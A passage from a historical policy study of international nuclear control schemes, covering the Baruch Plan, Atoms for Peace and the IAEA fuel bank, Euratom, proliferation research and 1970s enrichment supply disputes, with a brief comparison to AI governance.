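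A better timetable might not have solved this. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about that, because several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time. The State Department had tried a looser timetable in December 1945, in a draft that let the parties begin one stage before finishing the last. Secretary of State Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the version he took to Moscow. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

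### The vote of 30 December 1946

In the autumn the Soviet position moved a little. The historian David Holloway traces the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Molotov then accepted that these bodies could make day-to-day decisions without a veto. The two sides still disagreed only about the veto over punishment, which Acheson thought hardly mattered, and about which step should come first.

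Baruch wanted to force a vote before the end of the year. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he expected, and had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch. Acheson suggested instead that a committee spend 30 to 90 days studying what control required at each step, from mining the material to using it. This would give a scientific basis for judging whether the two sides could agree. But he and his colleagues decided not to stand in Baruch's way, provided that the vote took stock of progress and was not treated as final. By 8 November, Truman was preparing a letter to confirm Baruch's course, according to Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946). Baruch put his text before the commission on 5 December.

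Baruch won the commission's vote on 30 December 1946 by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported this result in a cable home that evening. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the next day's New York Herald Tribune, gives the same tally and puts the vote at 3:27 in the afternoon. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Some later accounts, including OSTI's *International Control*, a U.S. Department of Energy history, date the vote to 31 December, which is when the report went to the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point place the vote in the Council itself, but it took place in the commission.

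The commission's 85-page report called for an international agency to manage the plants making nuclear fuel, and for a treaty that would ban national atomic weapons and deny any wilful violator the protection of a veto. According to the Australian cable, Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's system, that its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much else the members agreed on, but did not press the idea.

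Baruch left office on 4 January 1947. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote had no legal effect because the commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Deadlock and the Soviet bomb

The Security Council took up the report in February 1947 and sent the problem back to the commission in March. In June the Soviet Union made new proposals, but a U.S. government chronology published by ICAAD describes the Soviet position as essentially unchanged after 1946. The commission's second report, in September, settled nothing. By then even Oppenheimer had given up, and he went to see Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

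The commission admitted a stalemate in its third report, in May 1948, and the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. According to United Nations records, the Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, objected in the Security Council that a suspension would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Assembly pressed the commission's members to keep talking. When the members discussed quotas for atomic production that autumn, the Soviet government told its delegation to insist that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

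The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, surprising most American intelligence and military planners. Wu dates the test to 23 September, the day Truman announced it. The talks stopped in November, by which time the American stockpile had grown to more than a hundred bombs.

### Why the talks failed

Of the causes of the plan's failure, the Soviet decision to build a bomb is the hardest to dismiss. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have provoked it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This is a diplomat's recollection, not a record of what Stalin said, but it fits the dates. It also implies that both governments were partly responsible for the failure.

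American leaders were in no hurry because they expected to stay ahead. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly relied partly on his belief that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore and on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's supply, which he claimed controlled 97% of output. Secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing openly for their much shorter estimate. Anyone who believed Groves would not have expected failure at the UN to do much harm. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted if it insisted: "After all, we've got it and they haven't".

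Secrecy about the atomic bomb often left Americans themselves uninformed, and the United States was refusing to trade away an arsenal that its own leaders greatly overestimated. In January 1946, military planners called for 196 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few existed. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports the common view that the hidden wartime project made Moscow mistrustful. This is plausible, but Soviet spies had already told Stalin a good deal about the project.

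Domestic politics narrowed the choices further. Congress was also fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States strengthened the military's supporters and made sharing look reckless. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists put far more effort that year into the domestic law than into examining the plans for international control. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran also led the American and Soviet governments to expect the worst of each other. Historians disagree about how much the spying mattered. Katherine Sibley argues that it undermined trust, while Gregg Herken gives it little weight in American policy towards Moscow.

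Baruch's terms seem to explain how the talks failed better than why they failed. They made refusal easy to justify and tied American prestige to a veto clause of little practical use. Some historians doubt that Baruch wanted an agreement. Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while Herken points to his vanity and his caution about what the United States might lose. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think that Moscow likewise offered the Gromyko Plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme. John Lewis Gaddis thinks that Truman had already weakened his bargaining position in late 1945 by committing to international control before getting anything in return.

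### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They can imagine success only if something fundamental had been different, for example if the two powers had been equal in both conventional and atomic arms, had had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or had been far more afraid of an arms race. They also cite Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

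Surprisingly, a scheme to hand a whole industry to an international body became the official policy of the only country that had the bomb. This has been credited to the shock of Hiroshima, the recent war, hopes for the new United Nations, and hard campaigning by prestigious scientists. But support was shallow. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted the powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. By mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda. The plan's ten votes out of twelve are therefore weak evidence of how many governments would have let foreigners run their mines.

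The study advises advocates to build coalitions that include hard-headed nationalists, whose support is valuable but short-lived. They should also look for officials close to retirement, such as Stimson, who argued for an atomic agreement with Moscow just before leaving office. Technical experts should help draft the proposals and also learn politics. Oppenheimer lost influence after the 1946 report, partly because he had made a poor impression on Truman at their first private meeting. The study also warns that experts can place too much hope in a technical fix, as the consultants did with denatured fuel.

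Zaidi and Dafoe caution against generalising too far from their findings. They have a single case, they rely mostly on other historians, and they know much more about Washington than about Moscow. They also list ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early atomic programmes. Its accidents may be harder to foresee and manage, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country is doing. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more of them, but they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful to a rival. If that is right, the leader in AI would have even less reason to give up its lead than the United States had in 1946.

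### Whether the original design would have done better

Without Baruch's changes, the plan would have avoided Gromyko's objection about the veto, one of his three. It might have avoided another, because the consultants had been willing to let the Security Council supervise the Authority. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version.

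The Soviets would still have objected to the sequence, since the original plan followed the same order. The first detailed Soviet attack on the Baruch Plan, published in Pravda, focused on why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process. The original plan would also have sent more foreigners into the Soviet Union, since the Authority's own staff would have run the mines, and Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind. It is also unclear whether the Senate would have ratified a treaty with no penalties for cheating. Acheson's version would probably have kept the talks going longer and left the Soviet Union with a weaker excuse for refusing. But it seems unlikely to have persuaded Stalin to stop building the bomb or Truman to give his up first.

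## Atoms for Peace and the bank the IAEA was meant to be, 1953 to 1973

By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, and neither would hand its nuclear industry to an international body. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan in *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower 1953), his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December. Governments would keep their plants and weapons but contribute some of their uranium and plutonium to a common store for peaceful use. He called this store a bank and proposed a new agency to run it. That agency became the IAEA, which held almost no material in the bank during its first half-century.

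### A bank to drain the stockpiles

In the speech, Eisenhower asked the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet government, to begin and continue making joint contributions from their stocks. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to farming, medicine and above all electricity in "power-starved areas". He admitted that the first contributions would be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that it could begin without a worldwide inspection system, an issue that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Three days later, he wrote to his brother Milton that he hoped "a gradual approach" might succeed where Baruch had failed (quoted in Timerbaev and Welsh 1994, *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Arms Control*).

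He also had a military motive. Nuclear Policy 101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) traces it to American fears of a "knockout blow", a surprise attack that would destroy the country's hundred largest cities, and with them the industry it needed to fight a long war. In 1950 the National Security Council estimated that this would take 200 bombs, half of which would reach their targets, and that the Soviet Union would have that many by mid-1954. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb 20 times as powerful as its first. Eisenhower thought of the bank the same month.

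Contributions would weaken the side with the smaller stockpile more. Suppose the United States has 100 units of bomb material and the Soviet Union has 20. If the Americans contribute 15 units and the Soviets 5, the Americans have given three times as much, yet the ratio between their stockpiles has grown from 5 to 1 to almost 5.7 to 1. The ratio grows whenever the Americans give less than five units for each Soviet unit. Eisenhower's staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor", and two days after the speech he wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times what the Russians gave and still improve its position.

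The calculation had two weaknesses. First, both countries were still producing bomb material, so a stockpile would shrink only if its owner contributed more than it produced, and the speech did not propose ending production. Second, as Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out, hydrogen bombs need much less fissile material for the same explosive power, so a Soviet Union that mastered them could threaten a knockout blow with a fairly small stock.

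Strauss had a better answer to the danger of theft, which was to dissolve the bank's material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb. But this would have protected the material only while it was in the bank. When American officials discussed the plan in Moscow in March 1954, the Soviets asked how it could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since the reactors it fuelled would make plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101 acknowledges that the objection was valid and that Eisenhower and Strauss had not considered it.

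### What survived in the Statute

The Soviet Union at first wanted to prioritize an agreement against using nuclear weapons, but did not make this a condition for creating the agency. It also wanted the agency to refer security questions to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. It secured a requirement that the agency report to the Council, but on the agency's own board each member has one vote and none has a veto. In October 1956, 81 countries unanimously approved the Statute, which came into force in July 1957.

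The IAEA Statute still contains the legal machinery for a bank:

| Article | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| III | The agency may arrange supplies between members, and may acquire or build plants of its own if those available are inadequate | It must respect members' sovereign rights |
| IX | Members may offer nuclear material, which the agency may store or have delivered to other members | Each member decides how much to offer and may keep it in its own stores until the agency calls for it |
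| XI | The board may approve a member's project and allocate material to it | The recipient must promise peaceful use and accept safeguards |
| XII | The agency may require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it | This applies only to agency projects and other arrangements under its safeguards, and the country can have the plutonium back for approved uses |
| XIII and XIV | The agency pays members for what they supply and charges those who receive it | The charges must cover the agency's costs |

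Under Article IX, a member tells the agency what material it is prepared to provide. The offer then works like a line of credit. The agency can instruct the member to deliver some of the material to another member "without delay", or to send the agency what it needs for its own laboratories. If the agency holds its own stock, it must protect it against forcible seizure, and the Statute includes guards among the agency's staff. The agency must also avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region, a precaution the 1946 consultants had wanted too.

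On paper, these terms are generous to a country worried about losing its supply. A supplier cannot choose which project receives its material, and the agency may not attach political conditions that conflict with the Statute. When the board considers a project, it must take into account the special needs of poorer regions and whether the applicant could get the material elsewhere.

But Article IX says only that members "may" contribute whatever quantities they think advisable. The continuing joint contributions Eisenhower had proposed became voluntary offers, for which the supplier would normally be paid, and no article tied them to cuts in anyone's weapons.

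The plutonium clause is also weaker than its first version. The State Department's policy planners, under Robert Bowie, had recommended that the agency run international centres for enrichment and reprocessing, so that developing countries would have no reason to build their own. The plan was close to the 1946 design and ambitious for an agency that did not yet exist, when only four countries knew how to do the work. The American negotiator, James Wadsworth, then proposed a narrower rule under which countries receiving help with power reactors would surrender their spent fuel to the agency. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way.

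As adopted, Article XII lets a country keep the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors it names, including reactors still under construction. Only the excess goes to the agency. A government with a large enough reactor programme could therefore justify keeping nearly all its plutonium. Governments later studied an international plutonium store but never set one up, as Scheinman recalls in the Arms Control Association's journal.

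Washington gave way partly because it had designed the agency mainly to keep the Soviet arsenal below the level needed for a knockout blow, and a few kilograms of plutonium in a developing country seemed less urgent. Eisenhower also wanted the agency to exist quickly, and he doubted that economical nuclear power would arrive for at least another decade.

### Why the bank stayed almost empty

The United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, contained in enriched uranium, and promised to match whatever other countries offered before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, which raised the American offer to 5,070 kg. Together, the three offers would have been enough for about 171 tonnes of reactor fuel at 3% enrichment, which could run one large modern reactor for several years.

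The offers achieved almost nothing as disarmament. Eisenhower had been prepared to give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union, and he eventually offered about a hundred times as much. The American offer was still less than 1% of the uranium-235 in the highly enriched uranium that the United States produced during the Cold War.

Hardly any countries drew on the offers. The agency's first supply was of natural rather than enriched uranium. In 1958 Japan asked for about three tonnes for a research reactor called JRR-3. Canada gave the uranium to the agency, which sold it to Japan under an agreement of March 1959. In the next few years the agency arranged fuel, mostly American, for small research reactors in Finland, Norway, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo. According to Rauf, it did not buy a significant quantity of enriched uranium for itself until it stocked the bank in Kazakhstan.

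David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the agency for over two decades, blamed the market. Eisenhower had assumed that nuclear material would be scarce and that nuclear power was close. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* (1987) that by 1957 there was a glut of material and competitive nuclear power was still far off, so the agency's stores would have had few customers even if they had existed.

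This explains the 1950s better than the 1960s. After an American utility ordered the Oyster Creek plant, which Fischer calls the first truly competitive nuclear power station, orders for nuclear plants surged in the United States and then in Western Europe, Japan and elsewhere. The agency now had potential customers, but they bought their fuel directly from the United States, whose government plants dominated enrichment outside the Soviet bloc.

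The United States had built up this direct trade before the agency opened. Congress relaxed the secrecy rules in 1954, and by September 1956, a month before the Statute was signed, the United States had negotiated cooperation agreements with 39 countries. It also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors abroad. A country with such an agreement could get training, a reactor and fuel from one supplier, so it had little reason to ask a new agency in Vienna for them. The Soviet Union made similar deals with its allies.

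Suppliers had political reasons for controlling the trade themselves. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000. It found that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies, to befriend their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. It found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation decided who got help. A supplier that put its uranium in the bank would have lost this influence, because the agency's board would have chosen the recipients. Suppliers' wish to keep that influence seems to explain the empty bank better than the glut does, since it still applied when demand grew.

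Cold War quarrels made the agency even less attractive. Its board met six or seven times in 1958, often for a week at a time, and argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said after a visit that the Cold War was fiercer there than at the UN.

The agency also had no safeguards system in its first years. Inspectors from the United States or Euratom, the European nuclear community, checked some of the material that countries traded, and nobody checked the rest. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at the Norwegian research reactor it had helped to supply. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge the next year, and the agency, which had been meant to conduct the nuclear trade itself, gradually took over inspecting it from the supplier countries.

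### Euratom's monopoly

Six Western European countries gave a similar body much stronger powers. The Euratom Treaty, which Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed in 1957, set up a Supply Agency with the exclusive right to make contracts for ores, natural uranium and fissile material from inside or outside the six countries. The Supply Agency also has a right of option, which lets it buy what producers in the member states make before anyone else can. The treaty makes Euratom the owner of all civil enriched uranium and plutonium in the member states, much as the American consultants had wanted an international authority to hold title in 1946. Euratom's ownership is largely formal, however, because its members have an unlimited right to use the material they lawfully hold.

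The purpose was equal access, because the founders expected uranium to be scarce and did not want France, which had mines, or any large buyer to squeeze out the others. When the shortage did not appear, the Supply Agency, which began work in 1960, made little use of its monopoly. Its first rules let buyers and sellers of ore negotiate directly and then send the contract to the Agency to sign, and in 1975 it extended this procedure to enriched fuel.

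France tested how much of the monopoly was left. The treaty called for a review of the supply rules after seven years, but the six governments could not agree on new ones. France argued that the old rules had lapsed, and made contracts without the Supply Agency. The European Commission took France to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1971 that the rules were still in force. The Supply Agency has also occasionally used its power to refuse contracts. In the 1990s it limited purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union to prevent dependence on one source, and the European courts upheld its decision when a German power company sued.

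The United States offered Euratom, a regional body of allies, far more uranium than it ever offered the IAEA. In 1958 Congress authorised the supply of 30,000 kg of uranium-235 to Euratom, nearly six times the American offer to the whole world through the IAEA. Euratom had its own inspectors, and its members could not lawfully bypass its Supply Agency, whereas IAEA members could ignore the bank whenever a direct deal suited them better.

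### Plutonium from a peaceful reactor

The direct deals could supply a reactor without international inspection, as happened with India's CIRUS research reactor. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the 40-megawatt reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspectors to verify this. The reactor started up in 1960.

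India also learned how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. At a 1955 UN conference in Geneva, which the United States had proposed partly to win Soviet support for Atoms for Peace, French scientists published what they knew about the process. India opened a reprocessing plant near the CIRUS reactor in the mid-1960s and used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

If CIRUS had been an IAEA project, the agency would have had the right to send inspectors and to demand any surplus plutonium. But India had opposed a stronger version of that rule, and it could get a reactor from Canada without accepting the rule. A well-stocked fuel bank would not have changed this, because CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine. Nobody could have stopped the reactor by withholding enriched fuel.

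### Whether assistance spread the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his data on the 2,000 agreements to test statistically whether civil help generally has this effect, beyond a single case. He found that countries that had received more civil assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. He also included short case studies of India and Pakistan.

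His explanation is that assistance leaves a country with trained people, equipment and experience, which make a bomb cheaper and quicker to build. A government may accept the help with no intention of building weapons, then be tempted to build them years later when a rival alarms it. Fuhrmann found the link even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

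The result concerns relative risk, and the absolute risk was low. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, while dozens have received civil assistance. If, for illustration, a country had a one in a thousand chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, assistance that doubled that chance would raise it to only two in a thousand. A supplier deciding on one reactor sale may reasonably accept that risk, but it is harder to justify if dozens of countries will receive help for decades.

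Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civil agreements. Fuhrmann's own study of suppliers also suggests that if they favour the enemies of their enemies, they will often help countries that face serious threats and might have wanted weapons anyway. The Indian case partly supports his order of events, with civil help coming first, since Canada promised the reactor years before the Indian government approved work on a nuclear explosive. But some of India's leading scientists were interested in nuclear weapons early on.

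*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010), published in the same journal a year later, contains critics' responses to the study and Fuhrmann's reply. Matthew Kroenig had already argued elsewhere that the help that matters is much narrower: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold these, but if Fuhrmann is right, withholding them removes only part of the risk. In India the reactor and the separation plant were both necessary, and foreigners supplied the reactor and published much of the knowledge needed for the plant.

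Other critics doubt that civil programmes bring countries closer to the bomb at all. Hymans (2011) argued from the history of Yugoslavia that international cooperation can hold back a developing country's weapons capacity, because it strengthens the position of scientists, who may then pursue their own careers or leave. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepted that nuclear energy programmes add to a country's technical capacity but found that political effects tend to offset this. The programmes attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions, since suppliers can stop delivering fuel and parts. Both this finding and Fuhrmann's could be true, because Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied assistance. A country can receive a research reactor and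 training without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity, as India did in the 1950s.

Nuclear assistance seems to carry a risk of weapons proliferation even when it comes from the IAEA rather than from a supplier trying to strengthen its alliances. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) used data on the agency's Technical Cooperation programme, which provides members with training, experts and equipment. Earlier studies had left the programme out, although it is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving its help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

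Most of the programme looks much less worrying. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), describes a wide range of small projects, most of which use radioisotopes and radiation and have nothing to do with power reactors. The 1946 consultants had classed these uses as safe. Countries at odds with American policy have tended to receive more help while they sat on the agency's board, or after they made concessions on non-proliferation. Because help is not allocated at random, a simple comparison between countries that received it and countries that did not can mislead in either direction.

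The evidence is good enough to reject the 1953 hope that guarding the material in the bank would be sufficient. People trained for a civil programme can later work on a weapon, and a reactor keeps making plutonium after its supplier has left. How often this leads to a bomb remains disputed, but it depends heavily on whether the country can enrich or reprocess and whether it has an enemy that makes it want one.

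## Supply cut-offs and shared enrichment plants, 1974 to 1987

In the early 1970s, three government plants in the United States still did most of the uranium enrichment for countries outside the Soviet bloc. Between 1974 and 1978, the United States and Canada changed their supply terms so often that many customers stopped trusting them. Western European countries turned to two multinational companies, Urenco and Eurodif, while diplomats spent more than a decade trying to negotiate a broader arrangement.

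### The American order books close

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the enrichment plants, had long let customers order enrichment as they needed it. In 1973 it began to insist on fixed contracts. Customers had to commit eight years before the first delivery, buy for at least ten years, and pay heavily if they cancelled. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a report for the US Department of Energy, trace the change mainly to domestic policy. The government wanted private companies to take over enrichment, and firm orders so that it could plan ahead. Anyone whose reactor needed its first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

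The deadline set off a rush of requests. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that at the end of May the Commission's Brussels office expected orders for only seven European reactors. A month later it had 33 requests from Western Europe. The oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes there, and utilities had begun to doubt that Europe's own enrichment plants would be ready in time. Worldwide, the Commission had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and requests for another 91,000, but it could serve 320,000 at most, leaving an excess equal to about 44 large reactors.

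The Commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June. It had promised foreign customers "equitable access", which everyone took to mean first come, first served. Under that rule, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. In August, officials moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico so that every domestic customer got one. Altogether, 33 foreign requests succeeded. The other 45 foreign customers received conditional offers, which would take effect if American regulators freed some enrichment capacity by allowing power stations to reuse plutonium as fuel. During the suspension, the Commission had still signed contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them. Three days before he left office, Nixon promised that the United States would honour the conditional contracts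 whatever the regulators decided.

Customers lost confidence that the United States would always sell to them on equal terms, though none lost a delivery, since the first fuel was not due for years. Of the 27 customers that signed conditional contracts, all but two South Korean customers later dropped them, some because they had found an ordinary contract elsewhere. The fixed contracts also affected the natural uranium market. They required customers to deliver uranium to the plants on schedule, so customers hurried to buy it just as Australia was holding back exports. The American spot price rose from $6.50 a pound in June 1973 to $42.30 in April 1976.

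The shortage arose mostly because customers had ordered fuel faster than they could ever use it. In the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a commissioner asks Bill Voigt, the official in charge of enrichment sales, whether this had been clear, and Voigt agrees that it had. The US government let customers postpone or cancel without charge in 1975 and offered easier contracts in 1978, but some had already decided to leave. The owners of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor dropped American contracts worth about $1 billion and moved to Urenco and Eurodif.

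By Voigt's estimate, European suppliers charged them $20 to $30 more per SWU than the United States did. A 1,000-megawatt reactor of the time needed about 100,000 SWU a year, so the move cost $2 million to $3 million a year per reactor. Security of supply was only part of the reason they paid it. Voigt accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to support Urenco, but German customers had also told him that they feared being unable to get their fuel out of the United States.

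### New conditions after India's test

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, three weeks before the United States stopped signing contracts. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, considered the test a breach of their agreement and ended nuclear cooperation. India replied that its promise of peaceful use did not rule out peaceful explosions.

Meanwhile, other suppliers were offering the most sensitive plants to win reactor orders. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants along with up to eight reactors. France negotiated to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, American officials decided that inspecting such plants was not enough and that suppliers should stop selling them. South Korea, which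 relied on American protection, gave up its purchase under pressure. Brazil and Pakistan refused, although France later stopped helping Pakistan.

Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules, and eight more joined the next year. The guidelines they published in 1978 required buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought, protect it physically and promise not to make nuclear explosives. The suppliers promised only "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but in practice they almost stopped selling them to countries that did not already have the technology, as Scheinman notes in his article for the Arms Control Association. Some customers called the group a cartel, and many thought it broke the bargain in Article IV of the NPT.

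Canada went further and reopened contracts it had already signed. In December 1974 it asked its uranium customers to accept new conditions, including a Canadian veto over reprocessing the fuel or passing it on. Japan and the Euratom countries resisted. The conditions were especially hard for Euratom because its treaty let material move freely among its members, and Canada would not allow its uranium into France, which had not signed the NPT. After two extensions, Canada stopped shipments, in January 1977 according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group.

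The embargo tied up contracts worth more than $300 million but did not interrupt any country's electricity. Canadian officials had checked beforehand that it would not. Japan accepted the veto in January 1978. Euratom agreed only to consult Canada before reprocessing, and the two sides put off the rest of the argument. Canada had reason to settle because its uranium companies were losing sales and remembered the slump of the 1960s. The dispute also showed that suppliers' consent rights could overlap. Uranium mined in Canada, enriched in the United States and used in Japan could carry conditions from both suppliers, so Japan could satisfy one and still need the other's permission.

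The United States applied the same approach in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons now had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on American supplies. It also needed American consent to pass on American-supplied material, or to reprocess fuel that came from the United States or had been used in an American-supplied reactor. Governments had two years to renegotiate existing agreements to meet the new terms. A dispute over starting those talks delayed some fuel shipments to Europe by three to four months.

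GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found most of this renegotiation unfinished three years later. The European allies kept receiving fuel only because the president renewed an exemption for them every year, and each year there was a chance that he would not. Most large export licences were late. The law also promised a reliable supply to countries with good non-proliferation policies and directed the president to seek an international fuel authority, but the authority was never created.

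Neff and Jacoby's distinction between short-term and medium-term security helps explain why customers were alarmed even though no reactor had stopped. In the short term, buyers were very secure. Most countries with large nuclear programmes could have run their reactors for three to six years after losing all uranium deliveries, because of their stocks and the long time that fuel takes to make. In the medium term, buyers needed reasonable certainty that they could sign a contract on acceptable terms and that the supplier would honour it as written. The events of 1974 to 1978 damaged this medium-term assurance, and a fuel bank does little to restore it. A bank can replace a missing delivery, but it cannot stop a supplier from adding a veto over fuel that a customer has already bought. Neff and Jacoby also saw that such conditions could backfire by encouraging customers to build their own plants.

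### Urenco and the centrifuge designs

Western Europeans had wanted to share an enrichment plant since the 1950s, mainly for independence and to save money. France tried repeatedly to find partners. The United States objected when Britain considered helping in 1955, then weakened the case for a joint European plant by offering cheap fuel. Two partnerships finally succeeded in the 1970s:

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
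|---|---|---|
| Partners | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and, from 1975, Iran |
| Legal basis | A treaty between the three governments | A company under French law |
| Process | Gas centrifuges | Gaseous diffusion |
| Know-how | Shared by all three | Kept by France |
| Sensitive decisions | A joint committee in which each government has a veto | French authorities |

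Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed centrifuges separately before they signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and pooled their designs. One company, Centec, handled the technology, and another, Urenco, sold the enrichment services. A joint committee of the three governments decided on safeguards, the location of plants and any transfer of technology to other countries. Each government had a veto, so two partners could not sell centrifuges abroad over the third's objection. The IAEA's expert group later judged that good oversight of technology and staff under this model could make it extremely hard for one partner to break out alone.

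The leak came through an employee of a subcontractor, and a government's veto could not prevent it. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His job exposed him to centrifuge designs, and in 1974 he helped translate documents about an advanced German machine. The three governments had treated centrifuge research as secret since the early 1960s, at the request of the United States, but Khan's employer gave him wide access. At the end of 1975 he went to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts, and he did not come back.

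The list of firms may have been as valuable as the drawings, because it let Pakistan order components from companies that already knew how to make them. Khan ran the enrichment programme at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Its first centrifuge followed a Dutch design and its second the German one. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. The designs then spread beyond Pakistan, and in 2004 Khan admitted passing technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog ponders international 'fuel bank'*.

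### Eurodif and Iran's money

Eurodif needed partners for a different reason. A gaseous diffusion plant pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and it is economical only if it is very large. France already had the technology but wanted other countries to share the cost and commit to buying the output. These partners did not help run the plant, which stood at Tricastin in southern France.

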